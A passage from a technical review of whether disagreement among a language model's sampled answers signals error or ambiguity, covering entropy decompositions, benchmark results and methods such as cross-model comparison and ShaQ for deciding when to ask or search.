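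When a model's most probable answer is wrong, voting over more paths makes the error more likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.6. The correct answer wins 32% of votes with five paths, 25% with 11 paths and 2% with 101 paths. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that the chance of a correct vote falls exponentially with the number of paths whenever a wrong answer is the most probable, just as the chance of an error falls exponentially when the correct answer is. They conclude that agreement without labelled examples can certify only that an answer is stable. Ota and colleagues make the same reservation about their stopping rule, which controls the risk of misidentifying the model's most probable answer.

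Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can sometimes reveal an error that the first model repeats across its sampled paths. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least. Even in these cases, disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. The comparison helps only to the extent that the other models have not learned the same mistake.

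### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in whatever is being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra data will improve on a prediction of 50% heads.

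Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, apply the division to questions with several correct answers. They write p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's distribution, after grouping answers by meaning. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two, and it splits into two terms:

−Σ p* log p = −Σ p* log p* + Σ p* log(p*/p).

The first term on the right, H(p*), is the entropy of the true answers and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two differ more. It represents epistemic uncertainty, which a disagreement score would ideally track. The logarithms are natural, so the units are nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

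The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits language models loosely, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it "too crude" for them. For example, the ambiguity of the Canadian question seems aleatoric, but a single reply from the user removes it. Usage also varies. *Complementing Self-Consistency* applies "aleatoric" to the spread of one model's own answers, whatever its cause.

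### When one answer is correct

If a question has only one correct answer, y*, then p* assigns it probability 1 and H(p*) is zero. All the uncertainty is then epistemic, and the formula reduces to −log p(y*), where p(y*) is the model's probability for the correct answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy is informative in this case, though their result is stronger in one direction than in the other.

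High entropy guarantees some error. If the model's entropy H(p) is at least δ, then no answer can have a probability above some ceiling α, which depends on δ and on the number of possible answers. The correct answer is under the same ceiling, so

H(p) ≥ δ implies −log p(y*) ≥ −log α.

With two possible answers and a threshold of 0.89 bits, α is about 0.69, so a randomly chosen path must be wrong at least 31% of the time. With ten possible answers, the same threshold allows α to reach 0.88, and the guaranteed minimum drops to 12%. Even when the theorem applies, the majority answer may well be correct, for example when the model splits 60 to 40. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a measured entropy, because p is the model's long-run distribution and ten paths give only an estimate of it.

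Low entropy makes error unlikely but cannot exclude it. If H(p) is at most δ, some answer must have a probability of at least γ. For an entropy of 0.47 bits, γ is 0.9. Either that answer is correct and the model's error is small, or it is wrong and the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.1, which costs the model at least 2.3 nats. A model with a low average loss L, the mean of −log p(y*) over many questions, cannot afford many mistakes of that size. Tomov and colleagues turn this into a bound:

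Pr(correct answer leads | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) · Pr(H(p) ≤ δ)).

If the average loss L is 0.3 and 80% of questions have an entropy below the threshold, the bound is 1 − 0.3/(2.3 × 0.8), or about 84%. If L is 2 instead, the bound is negative and gives no guarantee.

This guarantee applies to a collection of questions, not to the particular one a user has typed. A model could satisfy it and still be confidently wrong about most questions on Canadian ministries, if those questions were rare. Computing L also requires knowing the correct answers, so the guarantee comes from labelled data and not from the agreement.

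### When several answers are correct

Tomov and colleagues use the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" Both Elsa and Anna are correct. In their count of English Wikipedia passages, the relevant fact appears 188 times for Elsa and 91 times for Anna, so they set the true distribution at 67% and 33%. A model that matches this distribution perfectly has an entropy of 0.63 nats, or 0.91 bits, which is just above Nan and colleagues' threshold. Their rule would therefore flag a model that has no epistemic uncertainty.

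The table applies the formula to three imaginary models.

| Model's split, Elsa to Anna | Entropy of its answers (nats) | Divergence from the true distribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

The model that almost always outputs "Elsa" has the lowest entropy and by far the highest divergence. Both theorems fail here because they assume that p* is concentrated on one answer.

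Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the model's answer probabilities can recover the difference. Let p be any distribution the model assigns to K answers. If the true distribution equals p, the divergence between them is zero. If the only correct answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, the divergence is −log of that probability. The lowest of K probabilities is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. Any function of p returns the same number in both cases.

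In the example, the 67–33 split is perfect for "name one princess". Suppose a model splits the same way when asked which sister is younger. Only Anna is correct, so the divergence is −log 0.33, or 1.1 nats, but the entropy is still 0.63.

Combining several models does not solve this problem. A common measure for such ensembles is mutual information, the entropy of the models' averaged distribution minus their average individual entropy. It is high when each model gives one answer a high probability but the models favour different answers. Another of the questions asks for one component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, and they occur as answers with similar frequencies. If three models each gave a different component with certainty, their mutual information would be as high as possible for three answers, even though their averaged distribution would be almost exactly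 right.

The proof covers only functions of the probabilities. A system usually also has the question, in which the words "name one" strongly suggest that more than one answer is correct, and it often has the reasoning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a second model that reads both, like the one in Nan and colleagues' procedure.

### How far performance fell

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They started from two collections, AmbigQA and MAQA, and had a model rephrase each question to request exactly one answer. For each correct answer, they searched Wikipedia for passages containing both that answer and a keyword from the question. A language model checked whether each passage stated the fact, and they used the relative counts of the passages that did as p\*. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.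 TriviaQA, whose questions have single answers, served as the comparison.

The researchers tested three families of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. Consistency methods measure variation in a model's output or, in one case, use the probability of its most likely answer. The researchers also included iterative prompting in this family, which checks whether the model changes its answer after reading a suggested one. Probes are small predictors trained on the model's internal activations. The ensemble method computes mutual information across the three models. The score in the table is the probability that, given two questions, a method ranks the one with greater true divergence higher. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUROC.

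| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by relevance (SAR) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
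| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on ambiguous questions as near-random, which is fair for MAQA\* but slightly overstates the problem for AmbigQA\*, where many questions have one dominant answer. When the task was only to predict whether the divergence exceeded a fixed level, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.78 for Gemma 3 12B on AmbigQA\*, against 0.54 to 0.58 on MAQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods did worse than guessing, meaning that higher entropy went with lower divergence.

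The problem was worse in larger models. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model's answers usually vary because it lacks the knowledge to answer, but a large model's may vary because the question has several correct answers and the model can produce all of them.

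The experiment's weak point is its definition of error. A model that always says "Elsa" never gives a wrong answer, but it scores badly because it mentions Anna less often than Wikipedia does. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people use, tended to settle on one answer in this way. Tomov and colleagues treat this as a defect, but it isn't one for someone who wanted the name of a princess. They acknowledge that no one has shown that language models approach Wikipedia's frequencies as training data grows, although counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

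Exact probabilities can be known in artificial settings. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote simulations of peer review, covert data transfer and credit default whose rules determine the true probability of each outcome. But they scored the probabilities that models reported rather than the spread of sampled answers, so the measurements of Tomov and colleagues still rest on estimated distributions.

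*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a definition of error closer to a user's. Its 539 sets of matched questions include some with several valid answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and a judge accepts any valid answer. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions and 0.429 on questions with several valid answers. The drop is substantial, but semantic entropy still predicts wrong answers fairly well.

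### What this means for a trigger

Tomov and colleagues restrict their argument to questions that would still have several correct answers after clarification. If a system responds to the 67–33 split by asking "Which princess do you mean?", the user can't give a useful answer, because either name is correct. A search would return both names and leave the split unchanged. The result therefore predicts needless questions and searches. Asking could still help when the user has a particular answer in mind, as in the Canadian case.

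This boundary is less strict in their data than in their argument. They note that MAQA is the only dataset they know of in which more precise phrasing cannot resolve the ambiguity, which implies that AmbigQA contains questions that a clarification would settle. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, quote one such question, about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite for continental crust and mafic rock for oceanic crust, so the user could settle it by saying which crust they mean. A split among sampled answers to such a question is a good reason to ask, even if the model has all the relevant facts.

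A trigger can also fail to ask when it should. *Why Don't You Know?* includes versions of its questions with essential context removed, so that no one could answer them without clarification. Every family of methods tested gave these versions uncertainty scores that were too low. A trigger based on such scores would ask too often when any answer is acceptable and too rarely when the user must supply missing context. Moving the threshold can fix one of these errors only by making the other worse.

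The spread of answers is also poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested single features of Llama 3.1 8B for this on AmbigQA. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while predictors trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity improved error prediction, by more than ten points for some scores. A developer who can see only a model's text output could not use the activations, but could have a model judge whether the question's wording is ambiguous.

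Another option is to clarify the question and check whether the answers still vary. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method that generates several clarified versions of a question, samples answers to each, and treats disagreement between the versions as a sign of ambiguity. For the Canadian question, the answers should all be "Borden" for the months before July and "Meighen" for the months after. If the answers still disagree within each version, the cause is probably a knowledge gap.

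For questions like the one about princesses, asking for every correct answer at once may be enough. Yang and colleagues, in an earlier study cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, found that entropy remained a robust measure on questions with several answers. This seems to contradict Tomov and colleagues, but they point out that Yang's models had to list all the answers in one reply. A complete list is a single correct answer, so paths that return different lists cannot all be right, and the theorem about high entropy should apply again.

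## Measurements on fixed question sets

For questions with one correct answer, the proofs link disagreement to error, but they don't show how strongly the two correlate in real models. Researchers measure this by running models on fixed sets of questions with known answers. If the ambiguous questions are also labelled, researchers can use the same runs to test whether disagreement reveals why a model is unsure.

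### How well agreement predicts a correct answer

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets, which cover arithmetic word problems, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships. For each question they sampled 40 reasoning paths at a temperature of 0.4, took the most common answer and computed three measures of confidence in it. The agreement rate is the share of paths that gave that answer, and the first–second distance is that share minus the runner-up's. The entropy-based measure is 1 − H/log k, where H is the answer entropy and k is the number of distinct answers. The table shows all three measures for a sample of ten paths.

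| Split of ten paths | Agreement rate | First–second distance | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The agreement rate is the same for the 6–4 and 6–1–1–1–1 splits, while the other measures indicate less confidence when there is a single strong competing answer. Plain entropy is higher for the 6–1–1–1–1 split, but dividing by log k reverses the order.

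Lyu and colleagues scored each measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a system that always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. They compared these measures with token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and its assessment of whether its answer was true, though they tested most models with only some of these methods.

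| Model | Agreement rate | First–second distance | Entropy-based | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384 |
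| Olmo 7B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.478 |
| Olmo 7B, also tuned on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

Sampling did better than the other methods in every row, but its margins on the open models were large because the only other method tested on them, token probabilities, scored worse than a constant 0.5. All three sampling measures also scored worse than a constant 0.5 on the last version of Olmo.

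Lyu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, and that most models, including all the larger ones, become better calibrated when they write out an explanation before answering. Both changes also tend to make models more accurate, and higher accuracy alone can lower a Brier score. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.16, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from accuracy rather than agreement.

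Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened the scores for both Mistral and Olmo. For Olmo, further training on human preferences worsened the agreement rate's Brier score again, from 0.239 to 0.268. Lyu and colleagues recommend the first–second distance or the entropy-based measure for models trained this way, but caution that the comparison is based on one pair of models.

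With GPT-3.5 Turbo, sampling three to five answers gave much better confidence estimates than sampling one, and the benefit levelled off after 15 to 20. These results are averages over whole datasets, where random errors on individual questions largely cancel out. A trigger decides about one question at a time, so the sampling error described earlier still affects it.

### What happens with newer models

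In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) used more recent models and a simpler rule. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were 50 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits.

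When all five answers agreed, they were wrong 9.5% of the time (40 of 421 cases). When any answer differed, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time (61 of 99). The published accuracy figures imply that the majority answer was wrong about half the time even when only one of the five answers differed.

Across all tasks, 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous. The constraint tasks make the method look better than it does on ordinary questions, because the software reduced each reply to "constraint satisfied" or "not satisfied" before measuring disagreement. A system that can run this check doesn't need to sample, since it can reject the replies that fail. The AUROC for predicting errors was 0.963 on constraint tasks, 0.680 on arithmetic (GSM8K) and 0.656 on multiple choice (MMLU). An AUROC of 0.963 allows at most two unanimous errors among the 30 on constraint tasks, so at least 38 of the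 71 errors on GSM8K and MMLU must have been unanimous. A trigger that fired at any disagreement would have missed more than half of the errors on those questions.

Arana and colleagues also report that answering only when entropy is below a threshold works equally well for any threshold up to 0.5. With five samples, the smallest entropy above zero is 0.5004 nats, from a 4–1 split, so all these thresholds give the same rule, which is to answer only when all five samples agree.

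Current reasoning models have had far more reinforcement learning than most of the models in these experiments. If that training concentrates a model's samples on fewer answers, agreement will rise on wrong answers as well as right ones, and a threshold tuned on an older model will trigger a question or search too rarely. The Olmo comparison is consistent with this, but its extra training rewarded answers that people preferred, not solving problems. Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often with reasoning switched on is also consistent, but it compares two modes of the same trained models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the training. Until someone measures that effect directly, it seems wise to retune the threshold for each new model.

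### The case against relying on consistency

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that unanimous errors show the whole approach is mistaken. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without knowing what the groups should be, and measures of their quality show only how tight and well separated the groups are. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning, while graph-based scores do so implicitly, by computing how similar each pair of answers is and estimating the number of distinct meanings from the result. In either case, a tight cluster shows that the model's answers are stable, but they can all be false.

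They also report that the choice of method greatly changes which questions look uncertain. They had Qwen2.5 32B answer a set of science questions, then compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. The list from semantic entropy shared about 24% of its questions with the list from a graph-based score, and about 15% with the list from the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. Two random lists would share 10%. So if a system asked the user about the most uncertain 10% of questions, the choice of score would change most of the questions it asked about.

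Chen and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a measure of uncertainty should reflect what the model believes, so high confidence in a false belief is a fault in the model, not the measure. They accept the distinction but reply that a safeguard is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, which is also how researchers score these methods. Another objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice. They reply that easy cases, in which the model is visibly unsure about its mistakes, dominate average scores such as AUROC and hide the confident errors that do the most harm.

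One proposal is to fix the false alarm rate very low, such as below 0.1% of correct answers, and then measure how many errors a method catches. Current methods are far from this in Arana and colleagues' results, where flagging any disagreement caught 60% of errors but also flagged 9% of correct answers. A trigger for asking or searching doesn't need a limit as strict as 0.1%, though. An unnecessary search or question takes some time and patience, and a developer might well accept nine of them per hundred correct answers to catch most errors.

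The critique is convincing about what a system may conclude when its reasoning paths agree, but it does little to weaken the case for seeking more information when they disagree. An error rate of 62% after a split is reason enough to do so. It would be a mistake, though, to answer without any other check just because the paths agree.

### Consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that more consistent models repeat more medical mistakes, which seems to go further than the clustering critique. But their measure of consistency differs from the agreement rate. They ask a model to produce something with a given property, then ask the same model whether its output has it. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to solve the rewritten question.

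They ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They then compared the results with how often each model repeated mistakes from a clinician-confirmed catalogue. After adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions, perfect consistency was associated with about three times the odds of repeating a mistake, compared with chance-level consistency.

This association appears only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical concepts within the same model, consistency did not predict mistakes (p = 0.66). The main result therefore depends on comparing ten models that also differ in many other ways. That result weakened substantially when they removed one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. A model that tends to approve whatever it is shown would score as consistent on many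 of the tests, and they acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

A trigger is usually used to decide which of one model's answers to doubt, and the study found no relationship within a single model. The study's results are more relevant to a developer choosing between models, who should not assume that the model that most reliably endorses its own work is the safest. They are also a reason not to let a model check its own unanimous answer.

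### Checking against other models

Chen and colleagues say their critique does not apply to comparisons between independently trained models, which can catch some unanimous errors. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes a score based on such comparisons, and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* gives detailed results for it.

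The score adds the average dissimilarity among a model's own answers to the extra dissimilarity that appears when those answers are compared with other models' answers. The model's consistency with itself cancels out, so the total is the average dissimilarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Suppose that a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that the other models give it 20% of the time, and that similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The first part is 0 and the second is 0.8, for a total of 0.8.

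The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared two answers from each with ten answers from a single model, so the number of samples was equal. On average, the cross-model score predicted errors better on all ten tasks. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, but by much less on GSM8K. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The starting values are close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, so each model's own consistency was a poor predictor of its errors on those questions.

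The gains look smaller when a system uses the score to decide which questions to answer. If it answers the 80% of questions with the lowest scores and declines the rest, replacing a model's own consistency with the cross-model score raises accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 59.5% to 60.2% on AmbigQA. On GSM8K, it lowers accuracy slightly, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

Comparing models worked best where questions had one or very few correct answers and the models tended to get the same questions right. Where many answers were acceptable, as in summarising a news article, models disagreed even when all of them were right. Sampling from one model has the same weakness on open-ended questions.

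The most useful result for a trigger is that the other models separated right answers from wrong ones best when the first model's own answers varied least. Some earlier systems consulted other models only when the first model's answers varied, which saves computation but skips the cases where a second opinion would help most.

### Whether disagreement reveals its cause

Even perfect error prediction would not determine whether a system should ask or search. The most direct test is whether a score can distinguish questions labelled ambiguous from those labelled clear. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that, on AmbigQA, semantic entropy did little better than guessing, while the model's internal activations did much better.

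Neither the number of distinct answers nor the gap in frequency between the two most common ones did better than semantic entropy, so the failure lies in the samples rather than the formula applied to them.

The advantage of internal activations on AmbigQA did not appear consistently on two other question sets. On TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the ambiguity labels, activations had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56 and semantic entropy 0.56. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, activations scored 0.49 to 0.60 and semantic entropy 0.50. The activations may reflect something particular to AmbigQA's questions or its human labels.

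Staliūnaitė and colleagues then tested whether knowing if a question is ambiguous helps predict errors. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and combined them using either the dataset's labels or a classifier's estimate of the probability that a question was ambiguous. The table gives results for Qwen3 14B on a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1.

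| Question set | Scores used | No ambiguity information | Dataset's labels | Classifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

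The improvement is large for weak scores and small when all six are combined. The classifier's estimate often helps more than the labels it was trained to predict. The researchers suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But in the last row, the labels give no improvement while the estimate nearly triples the score, so the classifier has probably picked up signs of error that have little to do with ambiguity. The columns with the dataset's labels are a better guide to what ambiguity itself contributes, which is three to five points for semantic entropy. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final results.

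One of their examples also shows why improving an error predictor may make it less useful for deciding when to ask the user a question. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). The predicted chance of error was 73.8% using semantic entropy alone. It fell to 0.0% when the ambiguity estimate was added, because the marking scheme accepts either answer. A user who wanted the other number would still get the wrong one. A system that decides when to ask should treat ambiguity as a reason for more caution, but here the ambiguity estimate lowered the predicted chance of error.

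Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested models trained to produce varied answers. These models' errors were only marginally easier to predict, so making samples more diverse does not by itself make disagreement more informative.

### Isolating each cause

AmbigQA mixes many kinds of ambiguity, and its ambiguous questions may differ from its clear ones in topic or difficulty. To remove such differences, *Why Don't You Know?* builds three versions of each question. GPT-5 rewrote each original question, which had several correct answers, once so that only one answer fits and once so that any one of the answers will do. It then removed a crucial detail from the single-answer version to make it ambiguous. People checked and corrected the results.

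In one example from the instructions given to GPT-5, the clear question is which club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup. The answer is Juventus. The ambiguous version replaces the tournament names with "all three of those tournaments".

Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions correctly and 71% to 77% of those that accepted any of several answers. On the ambiguous versions, they overwhelmingly picked an interpretation and answered instead of asking for the missing detail. Some models picked the same interpretation in every sample, so their agreement hid the ambiguity, while others switched between interpretations, which revealed it. A trigger based on disagreement could therefore work for one model and fail for another on the same question.

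No type of score was best in every case. Scores that combine agreement with token probabilities did best on single-answer questions, but token probabilities alone sometimes did better when several answers were acceptable. On the test that mixed clear and ambiguous questions, asking the model to state its confidence ranked first for Qwen 2.5 14B and second for Gemma 3 12B.

That last result may depend on how the ambiguous questions were made. A phrase such as "those tournaments", with no tournaments mentioned, can be detected as incomplete from the wording alone. But the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 looks complete, so a model would need the fact that the office changed hands that July to identify the ambiguity.

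### Varying the question instead of the answer

Since the spread of answers does not reveal its cause, several methods change the question and watch what happens. Input clarification ensembling, the 2023 method by Hou and colleagues that compares the answers to several clarified versions of a question, also measures how much each cause contributes. If C is the clarification and Y the answer, the total entropy splits into two parts:

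H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C).

The first part, the mutual information, is the entropy that clarifying the question removes, and it is used as the measure of ambiguity. The second part is the disagreement that remains within each clarified version.

Suppose the Canadian question has two equally likely clarifications. For "before 10 July", every path answers "Borden". For "after 10 July", 80% answer "Meighen" and 20% answer "Borden". Together, they give the 6–4 split, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two versions have entropies of 0 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.361. So 0.610 bits, the mutual information, come from ambiguity, and 0.361 come from the model's uncertainty about the later months. For the flashlight question, no clarification would change the 5–5 split between electrical and chemical energy, so the mutual information would be zero and the full 1 bit of entropy would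 remain.

The calculation depends on the model generating the right clarifications. A model without information about the handover might specify that the question means the head of the federal government. All the disagreement would then remain, and the system would misclassify an ambiguity as a knowledge gap.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, detect ambiguity without sampling answers. A model rewrites the question 20 times, software turns each version into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score measures how widely the vectors spread. For two vectors of length one with similarity s, the score is the logarithm of 1 − s², apart from a tiny correction, so it rises as the vectors become less similar. The score detected ambiguity better than semantic entropy and direct prompting on AmbigQA and another benchmark. They sample answers only to detect gaps in the model's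 knowledge, and they do not address confident errors. They also point out that disagreement among answers reflects a limit of the model only after ambiguity in the question has been ruled out, which suggests checking the question first.

#### Finding the ambiguous phrase

Clarification ensembling gives one number for the whole question, so it does not identify what to ask about. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides that number among the phrases in the question. One model marks the phrases that could have several meanings, another writes possible interpretations of each, and a third answers the question under every combination. A fourth groups all the answers by meaning. ShaQ then computes how much clarifying each phrase reduces the entropy.

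One of the questions is "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" Suppose "the city" could be either of two cities, and height could be measured to the roof or to the tip of an antenna, but only one of the two buildings has an antenna. The four combinations are equally likely but give only three distinct answers, so the entropy of the answer is 1.5 bits. Learning which city the user means removes 1 bit on average, and learning how to measure height removes 0.5, so a system that can ask only one question should ask about the city.

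In this example, the order of clarification doesn't matter. When it does, ShaQ averages each phrase's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the phrase's Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The values add up to the total entropy that the clarifications remove.

Lee and colleagues motivate this with a man in a suit who walks into "the bank". If the man is a robber, the bank can hardly be a riverbank, so clarifying one phrase partly clarifies the other. But ShaQ chooses the interpretations of each phrase independently, so its combinations include a robber at a riverbank. With independent choices, clarifying both phrases always reduces entropy by at least the sum of the reductions from clarifying each one alone, so the calculation cannot capture the overlap in this example.

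The table compares methods for detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA. The experiments differ in their setup, so only rows with the same answering model are directly comparable.

| Method | Answering model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 |
| Predictor on middle-layer activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Input clarification ensembling | GPT-4 | 0.61 |
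| ShaQ | GPT-4 | 0.66 |
| Input clarification ensembling | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.65 |
| ShaQ | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.64 |

On AmbigQA, ShaQ's lead over clarification ensembling disappears with the newer answering model. The lead is much larger on AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentences paired with possible conclusions, where ShaQ scores 0.78 and clarification ensembling scores 0.55 with GPT-5.4 mini. For real questions like those in AmbigQA, ShaQ's main benefit may be identifying a phrase to ask about, even if it is no better at detecting that a question is unclear.

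Lee and colleagues also applied ShaQ to simulated interviews in which physicians played both doctor and patient. When a patient described phlegm as "pretty dark", ShaQ marked the phrase as ambiguous, since it could mean infected or bloodstained. The doctor's next question in the interview was whether there was any blood in the phlegm.

### From predicting errors to correcting them

A fixed question set can show that a score identifies the answers most likely to be wrong, but not that asking or searching would correct them, because the experiment includes neither a user nor documents to search. Three of these papers also try to show that asking or searching would help, but each relies on an assumption instead of testing with a user or documents.

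Lyu and colleagues replaced the lowest-confidence answers with the correct ones from the answer key. Accuracy rose more when they used agreement measures to choose which answers to replace than when they used stated confidence. This confirms that agreement measures are better for finding errors, but the gains may be smaller in practice because a real search sometimes returns nothing useful and a user may not know the answer.

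Arana and colleagues had the models retry unstable answers with step-by-step reasoning, and report that accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. The higher figure leaves 40 errors among 520 answers, the same as the number of unanimous errors, so the retry must have corrected every unstable error without making any right answer wrong. They report 100% accuracy when they applied step-by-step reasoning to every prompt. GPT-4o mini had answered only 60% of the MMLU questions correctly, and it is hard to believe that one more instruction corrected all the rest. The figures look like the result of assuming that repairs succeed, so they are not good evidence that this one does. Arana and colleagues also caution that the comparison mixes the benefit of step-by-step reasoning with the benefit of choosing where to apply it.

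Lee and colleagues came closest to testing a clarification. They gave a language model the uncertainty scores for an ambiguous question and told it to rewrite the question as a user might. When the model saw ShaQ's scores for individual phrases, the average entropy of the answers fell from 0.375 to 0.337. When it saw only the semantic entropy, the average fell to 0.342. The model also changed fewer words with ShaQ's scores, 5.5 on average against 6.5. These differences are small, and the published averages are consistent with a sample of only 33 questions. The simulated user had no particular meaning in mind, so any rewriting that made the answers agree counted as a success. For example, changing "in 1920" to "in March 1920" would reduce the entropy of the Canadian question to zero, but the student with the letter from October would still get the wrong name.

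## Experiments in which disagreement prompts a search

In the basic experiment, a model answers a question several times without any documents. Software then scores how much the answers differ, for example by their entropy. If the score is below a threshold, the system returns the majority answer. If it is above, the system searches for documents, puts them before the question in the prompt and has the model answer again. Nan and colleagues ran a version in which a second model chose what to search for. The probe questions that Liu and colleagues generate from conflicting claims could also serve as search queries.

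A trigger should be compared with two simpler policies, never searching and always searching. Beating never searching shows only that documents help. Always searching is the harder test because it needs no score and only one answer from the model.

### How a search can spoil a correct answer

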